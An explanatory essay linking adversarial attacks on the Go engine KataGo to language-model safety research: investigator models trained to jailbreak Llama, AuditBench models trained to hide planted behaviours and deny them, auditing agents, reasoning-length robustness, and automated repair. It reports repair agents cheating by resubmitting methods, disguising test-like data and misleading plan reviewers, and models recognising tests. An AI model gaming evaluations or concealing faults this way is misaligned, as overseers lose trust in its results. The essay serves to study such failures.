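The closest equivalent of the Go adversary is an investigator model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained several of them in a project involving Stanford and the research organisation Transluce. The investigator receives a description of a reply and must write a prompt that makes the target produce it. Its training has three steps:

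1. The target answers a large number of ordinary prompts, and the investigator learns to work backwards from each reply to the prompt.
2. The investigator proposes several prompts for a wanted reply, and training favours those that make the target most likely to give it.
3. The second step repeats with a penalty for strategies the investigator has already found.

Without the penalty, the investigator tended to settle on one strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the desired text. One working strategy is enough for an attacker, but an auditor also wants to find the others.

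The main target was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the main investigator started from a model of the same size. After the first step, it got harmful replies to 42 per cent of 50 test requests, with 25 attempts at each. After the second, it succeeded on 98 per cent. The improvement came from training against the target, not from using a more capable model. Investigators with only 1 billion parameters also learned to jailbreak the larger model. These success rates may be slightly too high, since the automatic grader sometimes counts a harmless reply as harmful.

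Training the investigator required the probability that the target model gives to a particular reply, which an ordinary chat window does not show. The Go adversary had similar gray-box access. Once trained, the investigator can try its prompts on other models without that access. The prompts succeeded on 98 per cent of the requests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 26 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 16 or 28 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, depending on how the team entered the prompt.

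The last two results may be partly due to human attackers, because the first training step used real people's conversations with chatbots, which can include jailbreaks those people invented. When the team used machine-written conversations instead, the attacks the investigator found itself still succeeded 88 per cent of the time on the larger Llama model, a relative of its target, but 0 per cent on Claude and at most 8 per cent on GPT-4o. Panfilov and colleagues also note that attackers trained on one model often do badly against newer ones. An auditor without access to the target's probabilities may therefore need to start from a closely related model.

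Investigators also need a training signal. If a behaviour is very rare, nearly every prompt fails and the investigator can't tell which came closest. The Go researchers solved a similar problem by starting with weaker opponents. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR AI, describes another solution, in which a separate model proposes examples of the behaviour to provide a smoother reward.

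### Looking for a fault that nobody has described

Li's investigators knew which reply to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has a harder job, which researchers study by planting faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. The team also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

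The auditor was an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. In that tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

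Tools that read or change the target's internal activity helped less. Some revealed useful evidence, but the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

The agent's success also depended on how the team had planted the behaviour. Half of the versions had learned it from documents that described it, and with the best tool the agent exposed it in more than 80 per cent of runs on these. The others had learned it from sample conversations. The tool helped much less with them, and it gave almost no advantage on those that had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Nobody knows which of these artificial faults most resembles one that arises by accident, so none of the percentages is a good forecast for a real audit. The agent also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor would not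 know.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post by Anthropic researchers, used a game that human research teams had played earlier, in which the auditor must discover a model's hidden goal. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

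If the attempts were independent, a set of only four would include a correct answer 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and a set of ten would do so 75 per cent of the time. The system combining "many" agents reached just 42 per cent, which suggests either that the agents made the same mistakes or that the system had trouble recognising the right answer. The Go adversary never had the second problem, because capturing KataGo's stones showed that its attack had worked.

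These audits differ in what access the auditor had, and some did not involve a weaker auditor at all.

| Auditor | Was it weaker than its target? | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues' attackers | In many pairs | Prompts and replies |
| Li and colleagues' investigators | The 1-billion-parameter ones were | Probabilities of chosen replies during training, then only prompts and replies |
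| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent | Probably not, since Haiku 4.5 is a much newer model | Chat, plus control over the raw text for the best tool |
| Anthropic's hidden-goal agent | Not the question tested | Chat, data and internal activity |

A lack of general capability therefore can't explain most of the failures in *AuditBench*. More capable auditing models may help, but they will also have to interpret evidence better. The Alignment Forum version of the Anthropic post reports that the company was already using its agents to help audit Claude 4, so developers are using auditing agents alongside other methods before the agents are reliable.

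### Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers can let them reason for longer. This resembles giving KataGo more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave more reasoning time to two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not trained to resist the attacks they tested. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, although there were important exceptions.

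KataGo gained much less from search, which repeatedly uses the same network that evaluates the loop incorrectly. A language model may gain more from reasoning because it can check a request against rules it already knows.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps a model resist an attack more when the parts of the attack resemble things the model has seen in training. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most from extra reasoning, so a developer could make longer reasoning more effective by first training the model briefly on attacks.

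One repaired KataGo network needed only a little search to stop the original attack, but a later one still lost most of its games to a new attack even when it searched deeply. Longer reasoning might likewise protect a language model well against familiar attacks but poorly against new ones, though the Go comparison alone can't establish this.

Reasoning can also give an attacker something to exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models become more robust when they reason for longer. (Tong Wu, the first author, is not KataGo's developer.) But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Presumably it gives harmful material more places to appear, even if the final answer is safe. An auditor should therefore test a model at several lengths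 of reasoning and check everything users will be able to see.

Larger models may also be more robust, but attackers can use more computation too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much attackers and defenders gain from additional computation. Nikolaus Howe wrote it with several others, including Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng, who both worked on the Go attacks. According to Panfilov and colleagues, it found some early evidence that larger models in one family better resist a particular automated attack. It also concluded that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders gain from using it for adversarial training.

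However, the side that needs less computation in a single round can still lose. In the Go experiments, defences took far less computation than attacks, yet the engine remained vulnerable.

### Can AI systems repair the failures?

KataGo's developers needed expert help to choose training positions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the equivalent work for language models. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

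For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the model and returned a score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to make the model copy a stronger one.

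On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method could succeed only by improving results on every test. If it achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53 per cent but the geometric mean would be 0. This requirement mattered because when agents worked on a single test, the repair generalised poorly, much like KataGo's.

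When the agents used several tests, the repairs did generalise. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not used. The methods the team selected for more testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also improved nearly all the results in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system puts the model through simulated situations over several turns.

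These tests are more demanding than replaying the attack used in training. But none of them involves training a new attacker against the repaired model, which is how researchers exposed the remaining weakness in KataGo. The language-model repairs could be more general than KataGo's, but they have not been tested in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat them on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. The result shows that it helps to be able to try many methods with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the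 agents had better ideas.

The team's monitoring caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents disguised training data that imitated the tests, or tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. The team did not report any method from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and made the final decision about which ones had cheated.

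In these experiments, the repairer was much more capable than the model it repaired. In one early study, the team instead had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on an index that combines many capability tests. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced a version that scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent.

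Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. The unfinished Opus had already received some safety-related training, so the examples may mostly have strengthened behaviour it had begun to learn. This would fit Burns and colleagues' explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation. The result is encouraging evidence that a slightly weaker model can help repair a stronger one, but a two-point gap is much smaller than the one between KataGo and its adversary.

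### When the model recognises the test

Fixing one failure can make another worse, as when KataGo's patch against early passing made it lose stones in seki. Chen and colleagues therefore had Sonnet work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to recognise that it was being tested (evaluation awareness).

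KataGo had no awareness of being tested, but in a language model such awareness could make a useless repair look successful. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of situations when it believes they are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, an auditor will see it misbehave in 15 per cent of them. Now suppose that new training teaches it to recognise three quarters of the tests but otherwise leaves its behaviour unchanged. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only 5 per cent and may conclude that the training removed two thirds of the problem, although the rate in real use is still 20 per cent.

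An automated repairer is especially likely to run into this problem, even without intending to deceive, because it tries many methods and keeps whichever scores best. Checking for evaluation awareness helps only when the check can detect it, and a model might recognise a test without showing it. The *AuditBench* models show how training can hide a fault, though they learned to deny their behaviour rather than to recognise tests.

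*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a broader version of the danger. Even if no AI system sabotages the work, automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not safe. The risk is greatest where people find the results hard to judge, which is why Chen and colleagues chose failures with established tests.

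That choice leaves out failures that nobody has thought to test for. Tests based on the Go weaknesses well known in 2021 would have included ladders and the Flying Dagger opening, but probably not cyclic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model being tested would find hard to recognise as a test.
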